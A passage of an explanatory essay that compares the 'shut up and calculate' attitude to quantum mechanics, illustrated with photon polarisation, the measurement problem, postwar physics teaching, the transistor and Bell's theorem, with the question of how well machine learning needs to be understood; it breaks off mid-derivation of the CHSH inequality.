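# "Shut up and calculate" and the search for foundations: what physics suggests about how much machine learning needs to be understood

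## Using a theory and understanding it

"Shut up and calculate" is a slogan for one attitude to quantum mechanics, the theory physicists use to predict the behaviour of atoms, electrons and light. It holds that physicists should apply the theory's mathematical rules and compare the results with experiment, without asking what the rules imply about the world. The rules work extremely well, but that question is still open after a century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophical Issues in Quantum Theory*, physicists and philosophers have no consensus on what, if anything, they can conclude about physical reality from the theory's success.

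People also use machine learning, in which programs learn from data instead of following written instructions, without fully understanding it. Its most powerful systems are neural networks, which engineers train with methods found largely by trial and error. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), Simon, Kunin and colleagues argue that a proper theory of these systems is coming, and they respond to researchers who think one is impossible or not worth the effort. Physicists and engineers have had similar arguments before, with varying results.

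A theory's *formalism* is its set of mathematical rules, which people can use to make predictions without saying what the rules describe. An *interpretation* is an account of what exists or happens according to the formalism. *Foundational inquiry* is research into what a working theory or method means, why it works and which principles it follows from.

### A rule for photons

Polarised light is a simple example of calculating without interpreting. The polarisation of a light beam is the direction in which its electric field swings, at right angles to the beam. A polarising filter passes light polarised along its axis and absorbs light polarised across it. For light polarised at an angle θ to the axis, the filter passes a fraction cos²θ of the intensity. The wave theory of light explains why. A field of strength E has a part E cos θ along the axis and a part E sin θ across it. The filter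 removes the second part, and intensity is proportional to the square of the field.

Now dim the lamp until the light arrives one photon at a time. A detector behind the filter registers a whole photon or nothing, never a piece of one, yet over a long run the fraction that gets through is still cos²θ. The University of British Columbia's course notes, *Photons and Polarization*, draw the consequence that each photon passes with *probability* cos²θ. A photon polarised at 30 degrees to the filter has the state

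|30°⟩ = (√3/2) |0°⟩ + (1/2) |90°⟩

where |0°⟩ stands for a photon that is certain to pass and |90°⟩ for one that the filter is certain to absorb. Physicists call such a sum a superposition. The squares of the two coefficients give the probabilities, 3/4 for passing and 1/4 for absorption. Of a thousand such photons about 750 will come through, and nothing in the way the experimenter prepared them distinguishes these from the other 250. With a tossed coin, a good enough measurement of the throw would predict the fall. The quantum state contains no further detail of that kind to measure.

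The second part of the rule is that a photon that passes through a filter leaves with that filter's polarisation. This explains a classroom demonstration that teaching notes from the College of Saint Benedict and Saint John's University present as the "three polarizer paradox". Two filters at right angles block all light, but adding a third between them at 45 degrees lets some through. Half the light from an ordinary lamp passes the first filter. Half of that passes the middle one (cos² 45° = 1/2) and leaves polarised at 45 degrees, so half of it then passes the last filter, which is 1/8 (12.5%) of the original light. With the middle filter at any angle φ to the first, the fraction is ½ cos²φ sin²φ, which is zero when the middle filter lines up with either neighbour and greatest at 45 degrees.

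When light polarized at 45 degrees reaches a filter set at the same angle, every photon passes. If the light were an even mixture of 0° and 90° photons, each photon would meet that filter at an angle of 45 degrees, and the filter would absorb half of them. *Physics 200 Tutorial 9*, a University of British Columbia worksheet, asks students what is wrong with saying that the light is such a mixture and that a filter merely sorts it, and this test is one answer.

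The rule predicts all of these numbers, but it doesn't describe what a photon does before anyone measures it or explain why one photon passes and an identical one does not. Paul Dirac, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, thought it was right to leave these questions unanswered. Dirac (1930), in *The Principle of Superposition*, the opening chapter of his textbook, described the photon as "partly" in each of two states and then warned readers not to give the phrase too much meaning. He wrote that the only aim of theoretical physics was to calculate results for comparison with experiment, and that a satisfying description of the whole process was unnecessary. In another edition, *Chapter 1 of The Principles of Quantum Mechanics*, he placed the question of what decides whether the photon passes "outside the domain of science". Lecture notes from the University of Texas still present the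 example in nearly his words and call such questions "illegitimate".

Philosophers call this general view *instrumentalism*. It holds that a theory is a tool for prediction and need not describe reality. The opposing view, *realism*, is that a good theory describes reality and that science should aim for such theories.

### The measurement problem

An instrumentalist can leave the photon undescribed, but the rule also refers to measurement, and a measuring device is made of atoms, to which the theory should also apply. Between measurements, a quantum state changes according to the Schrödinger equation, which is linear, so a sum of two states evolves into the sum of what each would have become alone. Suppose a device's pointer moves to "0" when it meets a system in state |0⟩ and to "1" when it meets |1⟩. If the system is instead in the superposition a|0⟩ + b|1⟩, the equation yields a|0⟩|"0"⟩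 + b|1⟩|"1"⟩, a joint state of system and device that singles out neither reading. To get a definite result, textbooks add the collapse postulate, a rule by which the physicist replaces the sum after a measurement with the one term that matches the result. No standard formulation defines precisely what counts as a measurement. The *measurement problem* is the question of how definite outcomes come about when the equation does not produce them.

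The vagueness does no harm in the laboratory. The physicist John Bell described the working rule, which is to treat more of the apparatus as quantum when in doubt, until adding more makes no practical difference to the predictions. For the theory, Bell said that either the quantum state leaves something out or the equation is wrong. Pilot-wave theory takes the first option and adds particles with definite paths, while collapse theories take the second and alter the equation. In a third family, the many-worlds interpretations, neither is true and every outcome occurs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that pilot-wave and collapse theories are separate physical theories, so "interpretation" is a loose word for them. All these approaches share a core of recipes for calculating the probabilities of experimental results.

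### Where the phrase comes from

The slogan is much younger than the attitude. N. David Mermin, a physicist at Cornell University, put it into print in April 1989 in "What's Wrong with This Pillow?", a column for *Physics Today*. He wrote that if he had to sum up in one sentence what the Copenhagen interpretation said to him, it would be "Shut up and calculate!" The next sentence, which people rarely quote, is "But I won't shut up." Mermin was complaining about physicists who make quantum mechanics sound ordinary and so remove the stimulus to ask what it has to teach about the limits of human thought. But he also thought that month that it was foolish to demand an explanation beyond "that's what the calculation gives" for the strange correlations the theory predicts between distant particles. For him, the interesting question was why thoughtful people still want one.

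Fifteen years later, in *Could Feynman Have Said This?*, Mermin (2004) explained what had inspired the line. When he asked conceptual questions as a graduate student at Harvard, his professors warned him that such "frivolities" would keep him from getting his PhD and told him to "get back to serious business and produce some results". He did, and he recalled with some irony that he "probably turned out much the better for it".

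By then, people online were attributing the phrase to the physicist Richard Feynman. Mermin had forgotten his own column and feared for a while that he had plagiarised the phrase. He found about a dozen web pages that credited Feynman, none with a source, and suspected the "Matthew effect", the sociologist Robert Merton's name for the tendency to give credit to the most eminent candidate. He asked readers for evidence, and more than 40 wrote to him. Mermin (2005) reported in *Misattribution and the Matthew Effect* that nobody could cite a text or remember Feynman saying it. In 2015 he told the website Today in Science History that he had concluded Feynman never said it, though "it's hard to prove a negative" (*N. David Mermin Quotes*).

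In the 2004 column Mermin also took back the phrase as a fair summary of the Copenhagen interpretation. He called it "snide and mindlessly dismissive", regretted having described the interpretation in "such foolish terms", and said he now held a milder opinion of it. The interpretation is hard to summarize fairly because its name loosely covers the views of Niels Bohr and his associates, who differed among themselves, and since the 1950s people have used the name for whatever they consider orthodox.

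### How developers train a neural network

A neural network is a long formula. It takes in numbers that encode an image or a stretch of text and puts out numbers that encode a label, say, or the next word. On the way it combines its inputs with adjustable numbers called *weights*, of which a large network has billions. Nobody sets these by hand. Developers start from random values and choose a *loss*, a single number that measures how badly the network's outputs fit the training data. Calculus then gives the *gradient*, which tells for each weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. *Gradient descent* moves every weight a small step the other way, and repeats:

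new weights = old weights − η × gradient of the loss

The factor η is the *learning rate*. It is a *hyperparameter*, a setting that developers choose before training, like the network's width.

A network with one weight, w, shows why the choice of learning rate, η, matters. Let the loss be 2w², so that the best value is w = 0 and the gradient is 4w. Start at w = 10. With η = 0.1, the weight goes to 6, then 3.6, then 2.16, and continues towards 0. With η = 0.6, it goes to −14, then 19.6, then about −27, because each step overshoots 0 by more than the last. The weight diverges when η is greater than 2 divided by the curvature of the loss (how quickly its slope changes). Here the curvature is 4, so the limit is 0.5. In a real network, the curvature differs from one direction to another and changes during training, so this calculation can't determine in advance which learning rates will work.

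The procedure is simple, but its scale makes it expensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. It adds that recent gains have come increasingly from further training after the main run and from extra computation while the system is in use.

Simon and colleagues stress that researchers can record every weight and gradient at every step of training, and that a theory is hard to develop because the process is complex, not because any of it is hidden. But developers specify only the training procedure. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) says that neural networks "aren't built; they're grown", so researchers typically do not know how a model performs a given task.

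The difficulty with neural networks is nearly the reverse of the one in quantum mechanics. The photon rule can be written in one line, but physicists disagree about what it describes. Everyone agrees that a network is a very large set of numbers in a computer's memory, and the hard part is explaining how those numbers produce a translation of a sentence. Any argument from one case to the other has to account for this difference.

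### Four things people mean by understanding

Quantum mechanics lacks an interpretation in the sense above. In 1989 Mermin listed what a quantum state might be: a description of the system, a description of our knowledge of it, some combination of the two, or only an ingredient in an algorithm for computing results. The corresponding question hardly comes up for a neural network.

Explaining why a method works is a separate task. The wave theory explains the cos² rule in bright light by deriving it from the behaviour of electric fields. A theory that derives behaviour from the basic rules of a system, instead of fitting it to data, is a *first-principles theory*. Machine learning has fragments of one. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions mathematical bounds that are loose but help explain why networks trained on more data often do better on new cases, and proofs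 that gradient methods converge in simple settings. Another fragment concerns the dividing line in the example above. In experiments with gradient descent on the full training set, the steepest curvature tends to climb to about 2/η and hover there, where the one-weight calculation suggests training should fail. Theorists have since worked out that training continues largely because the overshooting itself pushes the weights towards flatter regions.

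People can also predict what a thing will do without being able to explain it. An *empirical law* is a regularity fitted to measurements and used for prediction without a derivation from deeper principles. Simon and colleagues point out that the laws of Kepler, Boyle and Ohm all began as empirical laws, and they include the regular fall in a network's loss as developers add data and computing power among the modern examples. The weakness of prediction without explanation is that it can succeed for very different reasons. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) observes that a model may have found a real causal structure, a stable correlation that nobody has explained, or an accident of its training data, and that tests on more data of the same sort may not distinguish these cases.

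The last kind of understanding is knowledge of how one particular system works inside. *Interpretability* research seeks this for neural networks by trying to explain a trained model's behaviour from its internal workings. Simon and colleagues judge that interpretability remains largely qualitative for now, and they compare it to biology and their own hoped-for theory of training to physics. Neither would replace the other, because a complete theory of gradient descent would not by itself reveal what a given chatbot has learned about its users, and a researcher could trace the mechanism behind that learned knowledge in detail without knowing why training produced it.

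### What the understanding is for

How well people need to understand a theory depends on what they use it for. They may need very little understanding to build something that works. Mermin remarked in 1979 that bridges would be no safer if only people who knew the proper definition of a real number could design them. Neural networks are a stronger example, since their builders lacked both the mathematical niceties and a general explanation of the method.

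People can also improve a thing by trial and error, as long as trials are cheap. But a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so Simon and colleagues include less hyperparameter tuning and better performance for a fixed budget among the practical aims of a theory.

It is harder to use a method in a new *regime*, outside the range of sizes, speeds or other conditions where it has been shown to hold. A regularity that held by accident in the old range can fail in the new one, even if it looked like the effect of a real cause. An explanation helps because it makes clear which assumptions it depends on, and an engineer can ask whether they still hold. An interpretation may help less. Physicists extended quantum mechanics from particles to fields without solving the measurement problem, which remains in quantum field theory.

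Someone may also have to vouch for a product's safety, which means making a promise about situations that nobody has tried. A manufacturer can do this for a polarising filter without any opinion on what photons do between measurements, because the rule is simple and the filter will be used in conditions where people have tested it. Developers of general-purpose AI are in a weaker position, because their tests cover a small fraction of what users will ask and they have no simple rule for the rest. How their models acquire new capabilities is "often difficult to predict, even for developers", according to a passage of the 2026 safety report quoted by Computer Weekly, and benchmark results alone are not a reliable guide to the risk.

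## American physics after 1945: quantum mechanics taught and used without interpretation

For about 25 years after the Second World War, most American physicists learned quantum mechanics as a set of calculation techniques, and their teachers spent little time on what the theory implies about the world. The Harvard professors who told Mermin to get back to serious business were typical of their time. In the same years, American laboratories turned the theory into devices, beginning with the transistor in 1947, so the period gives some evidence of what people can build while leaving interpretation aside.

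### Lectures, examinations and textbooks

Before the war, American students met the puzzles of quantum mechanics early. In *Quantum Legacies*, the MIT physicist and historian David Kaiser (2020) reports that conceptual questions filled nearly a fifth of the lecture notes from J. Robert Oppenheimer's course at Berkeley. Oppenheimer would try one clever way after another to get around the uncertainty principle, Heisenberg's limit on knowing both a particle's position and its momentum, and show why each attempt failed. He took his students through their first practical calculation only after that.

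Caltech's doctoral students recorded the change in communal notebooks, where from 1929 to 1969 they wrote down the questions asked in their oral qualifying examinations. In the 1930s examiners asked about the physical meaning of the wave function, the mathematical expression for a quantum state. They asked whether the Schrödinger equation describes its change "for all time", which raises the measurement problem, and then asked about the nature of observation. In 1953 a student who had prepared for such questions complained that his work on "paradoxes and queer logical points was of no use in the exam". Others advised their successors to memorize the standard calculations and give "the usual spiel". In written examinations at Stanford, Berkeley, Chicago, Columbia and MIT, essay questions on interpretation were still common in the 1940s, but standard calculations had replaced them by the mid-1950s.

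Some teachers still discussed interpretation. Lothar Nordheim taught a dozen students at Duke University in 1950, and in his first lecture he asked them what the theory's restriction to probabilities meant for causality. But at Chicago, Enrico Fermi spent half as long on the uncertainty principle as on the Laguerre polynomials, functions that describe the electron in a hydrogen atom. Feynman told his graduate students that questions of interpretation were "not necessary for the further development of physics". Freeman Dyson warned a class at Cornell that he would not follow the textbook closely because it had "too much philosophy".

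Kaiser collected lecture notes from first-year graduate courses like these and compared their content with the number of students enrolled. His lecture slides, *Cold War Classroom* (Kaiser, 2020), give the averages for the mid-1950s. In the courses he calls "philosophical", 12.8% of the material dealt with interpretation and the average enrolment was 12.7 students. In the "pragmatic" courses, the figures were 2.6% and 39.3 students. In a course of 40 lectures, these percentages would amount to about five lectures on interpretation and about one, respectively.

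Textbooks also changed. Two former members of Oppenheimer's Berkeley group wrote the best-known ones of the early postwar years. Leonard Schiff's *Quantum Mechanics* (1949) reaches the Schrödinger equation on page 21, while David Bohm's *Quantum Theory* (1951) reaches it on page 191, after several chapters on conceptual puzzles. Reviewers praised both, but Schiff's book became the standard one and went through two more editions. Politics may have contributed to this, since Bohm refused to name names before the House Un-American Activities Committee and lost his post at Princeton and then his passport within a few years of finishing the book. Homework problems are better evidence. American physicists published 33 textbooks for first-year graduate courses between 1949 and 1979, with 6,261 problems in all. Kaiser and his assistants sorted every problem and found that only about 10% required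 students to discuss anything in words.

Enrolments then collapsed. In 1971, 1,053 students registered with the American Institute of Physics's job placement service, and employers offered 53 jobs. Stanford's physics department admitted 37 graduate students in 1969 and 16 in 1972. In September 1972, short-answer and essay questions made up 40% of the department's comprehensive examination, nearly double their share in the previous decade. Textbooks of the mid-1970s included long lists of discussion questions, which made up more than half of the problems in one textbook by three physicists at Rice University.

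### Why teachers dropped interpretation

The puzzles were still open in the 1950s, and physicists outside the United States were still working on them. Kaiser therefore rejects the explanation that physicists had solved them and had nothing left to discuss.

War work is a more serious explanation. Thousands of physicists had spent the war on radar and the atomic bomb, where they needed numbers quickly, and the historians Silvan Schweber and Peter Galison have argued that this experience made them pragmatists. In a lecture at MIT, Kaiser (2020) called much of their evidence compelling but said it could not account for the shift in teaching. His best counterexample is Nordheim, who had directed the physics division at Oak Ridge, the wartime laboratory for separating uranium, and went to work on the hydrogen bomb a few months after his philosophical course at Duke.

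Demand from employers does not seem to explain the emphasis on calculation. In 1953, for the first time, more new physics PhDs took jobs in industry than in universities. But Kaiser found no correlation between the style of a department's quantum mechanics course and the jobs its graduates took, despite plentiful records of where this generation trained and worked.

The remaining explanation is class size. Kaiser (2012), in *Booms, Busts, and the World of Ideas*, calculates that the yearly number of American physics doctorates doubled every 1.7 years between 1945 and 1951. At the 1930s rate, doubling would have taken 18 years. Crowding could lead teachers to drop interpretation, because a calculation has a right answer and a teacher can mark a hundred of them. Edward Gerjuoy, another of Oppenheimer's former students, noted in a review of Schiff's second edition that in lectures on uncertainty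 or causality "the baffled student hardly knows what to write down", and that the instructor usually avoids testing him on it. Crowding also affected research. Berkeley's physics department, which had more than 200 graduate students in the early 1950s, let go of a young theorist who worked on abstruse points of quantum field theory. The chairman had no complaint about his research or teaching, but wrote that the topic could not "readily be used for Ph.D. theses".

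Comparisons between countries support the same conclusion. Britain and the Soviet Union also had surges in physics enrolment, and their textbooks contained few discussion problems until enrolment fell. France, West Germany and Austria had no such surge, and textbook writers there kept writing long chapters on interpretation, which American reviewers called "excessive" and "overdone". Few Western European textbooks had any homework problems, but in those that did, the share of short-answer questions was on average three times that in American textbooks.

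Kaiser himself said that the classroom figures behind this correlation "should be read with grains of salt". The notes to *Quantum Legacies* cite nine sets of lecture notes from these years, so the averages probably rest on about that many courses, and for some he had to estimate enrolment from the number of doctorates a few years later. The correlation may also partly reflect differences between departments. The philosophical teachers he names were at Duke, Nebraska and Minnesota, while Fermi, Bethe and Feynman taught in departments that led research in nuclear and particle physics, and they may have skipped interpretation because they did not think it worth the time. Feynman said as much, and Dirac had said the same in 1930, when classes were small.

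The homework figures have a different weakness because they count every problem that calls for words, including many that have nothing to do with interpretation. One of the new discussion questions in 1974 was "Does a blackbody always appear black?" The return of such questions shows that teachers with fewer students asked for more explanation, but not necessarily that they asked what the wave function represents. Smaller classes were also not the only change in the early 1970s, which brought campus protests against military research and cuts in defence funding.

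Still, the pattern holds between classrooms in the same decade, between countries, and within one country as numbers rose and fell. No rival explanation fits all three comparisons as well. Crowding probably did much to spread an attitude that some leading physicists already held. Kaiser denies that the new teaching was a "dumbing down", because the later editions of Schiff's book included problems for beginning graduate students that would have stumped leading physicists a decade or two earlier. But students had less time to puzzle over what the equations meant.

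### The transistor

A transistor is a small piece of semiconductor in which a weak electrical signal controls a stronger current. John Bardeen, Walter Brattain and William Shockley developed the transistor at Bell Telephone Laboratories. They relied on quantum theory at several points and on luck and patient trial and error at others.

The theory they started from explains why some solids conduct electricity. An electron in a single atom can have only certain energies. In a crystal, these levels broaden into *bands* of allowed energies with gaps between them. Felix Bloch worked out in 1928 how electron waves travel through a regular array of atoms, and in 1931 Alan Wilson used the bands to distinguish conductors from insulators. A completely full band carries no net current, because for every electron that moves one way another moves the opposite way, and no free states are available to change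 the balance. Metals have a partly filled band. In insulators and semiconductors a full band lies below an empty one, so pure material conducts only as far as heat lifts electrons across the gap. Their number falls with the size of the gap, E, roughly as

e^(−E/2kT)

where kT, the typical energy of heat motion, is about 0.026 electronvolts at room temperature. For germanium, with a gap of 0.66 electronvolts, the factor is about three in a million. For silicon (1.12 electronvolts) it is about four in ten billion, and for diamond (5.5 electronvolts) it is around 10⁻⁴⁶, which makes diamond an insulator.

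A trace of another element can change the conductivity enormously, and adding one on purpose is called *doping*. A germanium atom has four outer electrons and uses all of them to bond with its neighbours. An arsenic atom in its place has a fifth, which it holds only weakly. To estimate the energy needed to free it, physicists take the value for the hydrogen atom, 13.6 electronvolts, and correct it for the crystal. The surrounding germanium weakens the electrical attraction by a factor of about 16, which divides the energy by 16², and the electron moves as if it had about 0.12 of its usual mass. This gives 13.6 × 0.12 / 16², or about 0.006 electronvolts. The measured value is closer to 0.01, still so small that at room temperature nearly every arsenic atom gives up its extra electron. Doping with an element that has three outer electrons instead leaves a vacancy, called a *hole*, that moves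 through the crystal like a positive charge. Engineers call material with extra electrons n-type and material with extra holes p-type.

Researchers at Bell Labs discovered n-type and p-type silicon by accident. In 1940 Russell Ohl shone a light on a piece of silicon and measured a surprisingly large voltage. Impurities had separated as the silicon froze, leaving one end n-type and the other p-type, and the boundary between them produced the voltage. His colleagues in metallurgy then had to find out which impurities were responsible, and they identified phosphorus partly by its smell.

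In 1945 Shockley used band theory to design an amplifier in which a charged plate close to a thin layer of semiconductor would draw electrons to the surface and make the layer conduct better. In the experiment, the effect was more than a thousand times weaker than he had calculated. Bardeen realized in 1946 that electrons trapped in *surface states* would form a charged layer that shields the interior from the plate. Quantum theory allows electrons to occupy these states at the surface of a crystal, at energies forbidden inside it. Igor Tamm had predicted such states in 1932, and Shockley himself had studied them in 1939.

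His explanation gave the group a specific problem to work on, and they then proceeded by trial and error. In November 1947 Brattain, who was having trouble with condensation on his apparatus, immersed it in liquid and found that the plate's effect grew much stronger because ions in the liquid were cancelling the shield. The next devices amplified only very slow signals, so Brattain and Bardeen tried to replace the liquid with a thin film of oxide on germanium. Brattain accidentally washed the film off, so the gold contact touched the germanium directly, and the signal changed in the opposite direction from what they expected. They realized the contact was putting holes into the n-type germanium, and Bardeen calculated that a second contact would have to be very close to the first to collect them. Brattain wrapped gold foil around a plastic wedge, slit the foil at the tip with a razor blade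 to make two edges about 0.05 millimetres apart, and pressed it onto the crystal, and the device amplified on 16 December.

Even then, Bardeen and Brattain did not fully understand what they had built. They thought that the holes travelled mainly along the surface. In February 1948 their colleague John Shive put the two contacts on opposite faces of a thin slice, and the device still worked, which meant that holes could cross the interior. Shockley had already designed a transistor on that principle, with layers of n-type and p-type material instead of delicate point contacts. Others at Bell built a working one in 1950, after learning to grow suitable crystals.

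The group never needed to decide what a wave function is. The formalism gave them the electrons' energy levels, the probability that each was occupied, and the currents. A current of one milliamp carries about six million billion electrons per second, so a transistor's behaviour depends on averages, and nobody had to say what happens when measuring a single electron gives a single result. Believers in many worlds would calculate the same band gap as believers in pilot waves. Bloch taught quantum mechanics at Stanford in the 1930s much as Oppenheimer did, with plenty of attention to interpretation, but the band theory that began with his thesis works equally well for people who ignore interpretation.

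The group did need explanations. They needed the idea of surface states to learn from the failure of Shockley's amplifier, and the idea of holes to learn from the reversed signal. So the transistor is good evidence that people can do without an interpretation of the formalism, but not that they can do without understanding how a device works. It is also weak evidence for the postwar style of teaching, because Bardeen and Shockley had earned their doctorates in 1936 and Brattain his in 1929, before that style took over.

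### The dispute over whether anything is missing

Successes like this one support the view that quantum mechanics is complete as it stands. Christopher Fuchs, then at Los Alamos, and Asher Peres of the Technion in Israel defended this view in a 2000 *Physics Today* article, *Quantum Theory Needs No ‘Interpretation’*. They objected to articles that described the theory as in crisis, and wrote that experimenters would have reported a crisis long ago if there had been one. In their account, the theory is an algorithm for calculating the probabilities of large-scale events, such as detector clicks, that result from an experimenter's actions, and it does not describe physical reality.

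This removes the measurement problem instead of solving it. Fuchs and Peres imagine a physicist, Cathy, who sends a photon at a half-silvered mirror. One detector opens a box of cake, the other a box of fruit, and she eats what she gets. Her friend Erwin waits outside and calculates a state for her in which cake and fruit have equal weight. The state represents what Erwin knows and doesn't imply that Cathy ate both. When he looks in, he learns more and replaces it. Collapse is therefore a change in the description and needs no physical mechanism, just as none is needed to replace a forecast of a 35% chance of rain once it has rained.

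Fuchs and Peres also argue that pilot waves, many worlds and spontaneous collapse offer only an illusion of better understanding, because they add hidden machinery to the formalism without improving its predictions. They say the wish for a picture of reality comes from classical physics, which happened to supply one, and that logic doesn't require nature to supply another. When two critics answered that physical theories had always aimed at a coherent picture of the world, Fuchs and Peres replied in *Physics Today*'s letters pages that this was true of the past. They said they had given up the picture because of quantum theory, not out of a taste for positivism, the doctrine that science should deal only in what can be observed. They still saw value in foundational work, including the search for a minimal set of physical assumptions that leads to the theory, and they counted its unknown relation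 to gravity as an open problem.

John Bell had made the opposing case ten years earlier in *Against 'measurement'* (1990), published two months before his death. He conceded, in capital letters, that ordinary quantum mechanics is just fine for all practical purposes. But he objected that its basic rules use the word "measurement", which requires physicists to divide the world into a system and an apparatus without specifying where. He called this division the "shifty split". He also asked whether, if only measurements make quantum states jump, the world's wave function first jumped when a single-celled creature appeared or only once there was someone with a PhD.

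Bell then examined respected treatments of measurement to see whether they avoid the problem. For the joint state of system and device from before, a|0⟩|"0"⟩ + b|1⟩|"1"⟩, the terms that mix the two readings have no detectable effect when the device is as large as a pointer, so textbooks drop them. What remains is the two readings with weights |a|² and |b|², which looks like a list of possible results with their probabilities. Bell accepted the approximation but denied that what remains is such a list. The mathematics still contains one reading *and* the other, and anyone who interprets it as one *or* the other has added a rule, at a point where no practical experiment will reveal the difference.

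Fuchs and Peres can answer that the "or" is what an observer learns by looking. Bell had a reply to that too: "Information? Whose information? Information about what?" He thought that experiment was a tool for understanding the world, and that confining the theory to "piddling laboratory operations" meant giving up that aim. He also pointed out that the vagueness is avoidable, since pilot-wave theory and a 1980s collapse theory by Ghirardi, Rimini and Weber both remove the split. Rudolf Peierls, who had worked on the atomic bomb, responded in *In defence of ‘measurement’* (1991) with an account "at the level of logic of the working physicist".

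The philosopher Andrea Oldofredi raises a different objection in *Is Quantum Mechanics Self-Interpreting?* (2019), arguing that Fuchs and Peres did offer an interpretation, an early form of the quantum Bayesianism (QBism) that Fuchs and others later developed. In QBism, quantum states express an agent's degrees of belief, and Oldofredi adds that such a view cannot explain much. The Schrödinger equation yields the energy levels of atoms, but if it only tracks how beliefs change, it is hard to see why atoms should have those levels. One could raise the same objection about silicon's band gap, which existed before anyone had beliefs about it.

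The two sides agree about practice but disagree about what a theory is for, and the success of devices such as the transistor can't settle that disagreement. The claim that experimenters would have reported a crisis is weaker than it sounds, because experimenters mostly test what someone has given them a reason to test. For example, collapse theories predict small departures from the Schrödinger equation for large objects. Experimenters have looked for these departures and not found them, but they wouldn't have known to look without the theorists who were dissatisfied with the standard account.

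Calculation also needs an outside check. In *Shut Up and Calculate!?*, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit sympathizes with the slogan because so much writing on the measurement problem lacks a precise model that anyone could check. But his support is limited because of string theory, a proposed theory of all forces, in which physicists have set out to survey at least 10⁵⁰⁰ possible solutions. If the theory has nothing to do with nature, he points out, the survey will produce an enormous amount of meaningless data. Bardeen and Brattain could leave the deeper questions alone partly because their experiments on germanium showed within days when they were wrong.

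### What physicists believed a century on

For the centenary of quantum mechanics in 2025, *Nature* asked researchers which interpretation they thought best. *What Does Quantum Mechanics Say About Reality?* (Gibney, 2025) reports the answers of 1,101 people, most of them physicists. The table omits two options that drew 1% or less.

| Preferred interpretation | Central idea | Share |
|---|---|---|
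| Copenhagen | A particle has definite properties only when someone measures them | 36% |
| Information-based approaches | The quantum state represents information | 17% |
| Many worlds | Every outcome occurs, each in its own branch | 15% |
| Pilot-wave theory | Particles have definite paths, and a wave guides them | 7% |
| Collapse theories | The wave function collapses by itself | 4% |
| Relational quantum mechanics | States describe relations between systems | 4% |
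| Other | | 10% |
| None, or unknown | | 4% |
| No need for an interpretation | | 2% |

The figure for many worlds is a little unclear because *Nature* wrongly combined it with another approach, consistent histories, and later published a correction. Only 24% of respondents thought their chosen interpretation was correct. The rest considered it adequate, the best they knew of, or a useful tool. People who chose the same interpretation also meant different things by it. Among supporters of Copenhagen, 29% said the wave function represents something real, and 63% said it gives only information about results. Copenhagen was most popular with experimenters, almost half of whom chose it, and least popular with people who had researched foundations or philosophy, 20% of whom did.

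These percentages describe only the people who replied, who were 7% of the 15,582 researchers *Nature* contacted, according to Gizmodo's *After 100 Years of Quantum Mechanics, Physicists Still Can’t Agree on Anything*. Physicists who care about interpretation had more reason to answer, which probably inflates the 86% who said that attempts to interpret the mathematics are valuable. A smaller poll from 2016 suggests how large the effect might be. It covered 149 physicists of all specializations at eight universities, and 36% had no preferred interpretation. *Has Anything Changed?* (2025), a review of such surveys, calls its sample the most representative of any. The top result in the *Nature* survey does seem stable, since Copenhagen got 35.7% in *Big Mysteries Survey* (2026), which had 1,675 respondents, although many worlds got a lower share than in the *Nature* survey, at 11%.

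The inconsistent answers surprised Renato Renner, a theoretical physicist in Zurich who works on the foundations of quantum mechanics. They imply that many researchers use the theory without thinking hard about what it means. Renner did not criticize them for this. "We wouldn't have a quantum computer if everyone was like me," he said.

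## Bell's theorem and quantum information: a technology that came from foundational questions

The inventors of the transistor never had to decide what a quantum state describes, but several of the main ideas in quantum cryptography and quantum computing came from people who were asking what quantum mechanics means. At the time, most physicists thought such questions were settled or belonged to philosophy. Other ideas came from computer scientists and from physicists with practical problems, so foundational inquiry deserves only part of the credit, and it is hard to say how much.

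### The Einstein-Podolsky-Rosen argument

In 1935 Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen (EPR for short) argued that quantum mechanics leaves something out. Their example used the positions and momenta of two particles. David Bohm later restated the argument using measurements with only two possible results, and it is easiest to follow with photons and filters.

A calcium atom that loses energy in two quick steps can emit two photons in opposite directions with the joint state

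(|0°⟩|0°⟩ + |90°⟩|90°⟩) / √2

where the first symbol in each term refers to the photon on the left and the second to the photon on the right. Such a state is *entangled*, which means that physicists cannot describe it by giving each photon a state of its own. Each photon has an even chance of passing a filter at any angle. But if the two filters are at the same angle, either both photons pass or neither does. This holds at every angle, because the sum keeps the same form when one rewrites it in terms of any other pair of perpendicular polarisations.

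Suppose Alice, on the left, sets her filter to 0° and her photon passes. She then knows for certain that Bob's photon, on the right, will pass a filter at 0°, however far away he is. EPR assumed that nothing she does can instantly change anything at his end. In that case, his photon must already have had a property that guaranteed the result. Alice could have chosen 45° instead, so Bob's photon must also have had a property that settled the result at 45°. The quantum state contains neither property, so it is an incomplete description. Physicists call the missing properties *hidden variables*. A hidden-variable theory is *local* if the result at one filter never depends on the setting of the distant one.

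Niels Bohr replied in the same year, and most physicists assumed without much study that he had answered the argument. They also had the mathematician John von Neumann's 1932 proof that hidden variables were impossible. Then in 1952 Bohm published his pilot-wave theory, which had hidden variables and made the right predictions. According to *Alain Aspect's experiments on Bell's theorem* (Freire, 2022), nobody could explain for more than ten years how the proof and the counterexample could both be valid.

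### Bell's theorem

John Bell read Bohm's papers as a young physicist and wanted to know what was wrong with von Neumann's proof. Von Neumann's book had no English edition, so a German-speaking colleague told him what was in it. In 1953 Bell offered Rudolf Peierls, his supervisor at Birmingham, a talk on either the foundations of quantum theory or particle accelerators, and Peierls chose accelerators. Bell returned to the question ten years later, on leave from the European laboratory CERN. He found that von Neumann's proof assumed that hidden-variable theories obey a rule about averages that holds in quantum mechanics but need not hold in other theories. He also noticed that in Bohm's theory the setting of one measuring device instantly affects the result at another. In a paper dated 1964, he proved that every hidden-variable theory that matches the predictions of quantum mechanics must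 have this feature.

Bell's proof assumed ideal equipment. In 1969 John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt published a version for real laboratories, which physicists call CHSH after their initials. Alice chooses between two filter angles and so does Bob. Each records +1 if the photon passes and −1 if it does not. In a local hidden-variable theory, every pair leaves the source with properties that fix four results in advance: A and A′ for Alice's two settings, and B and B′ for Bob's. Each of these is +1 or −1. Now take the combination

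AB − AB′ + A′B + A′B′ = A(B − B′) + A′(B + B′)

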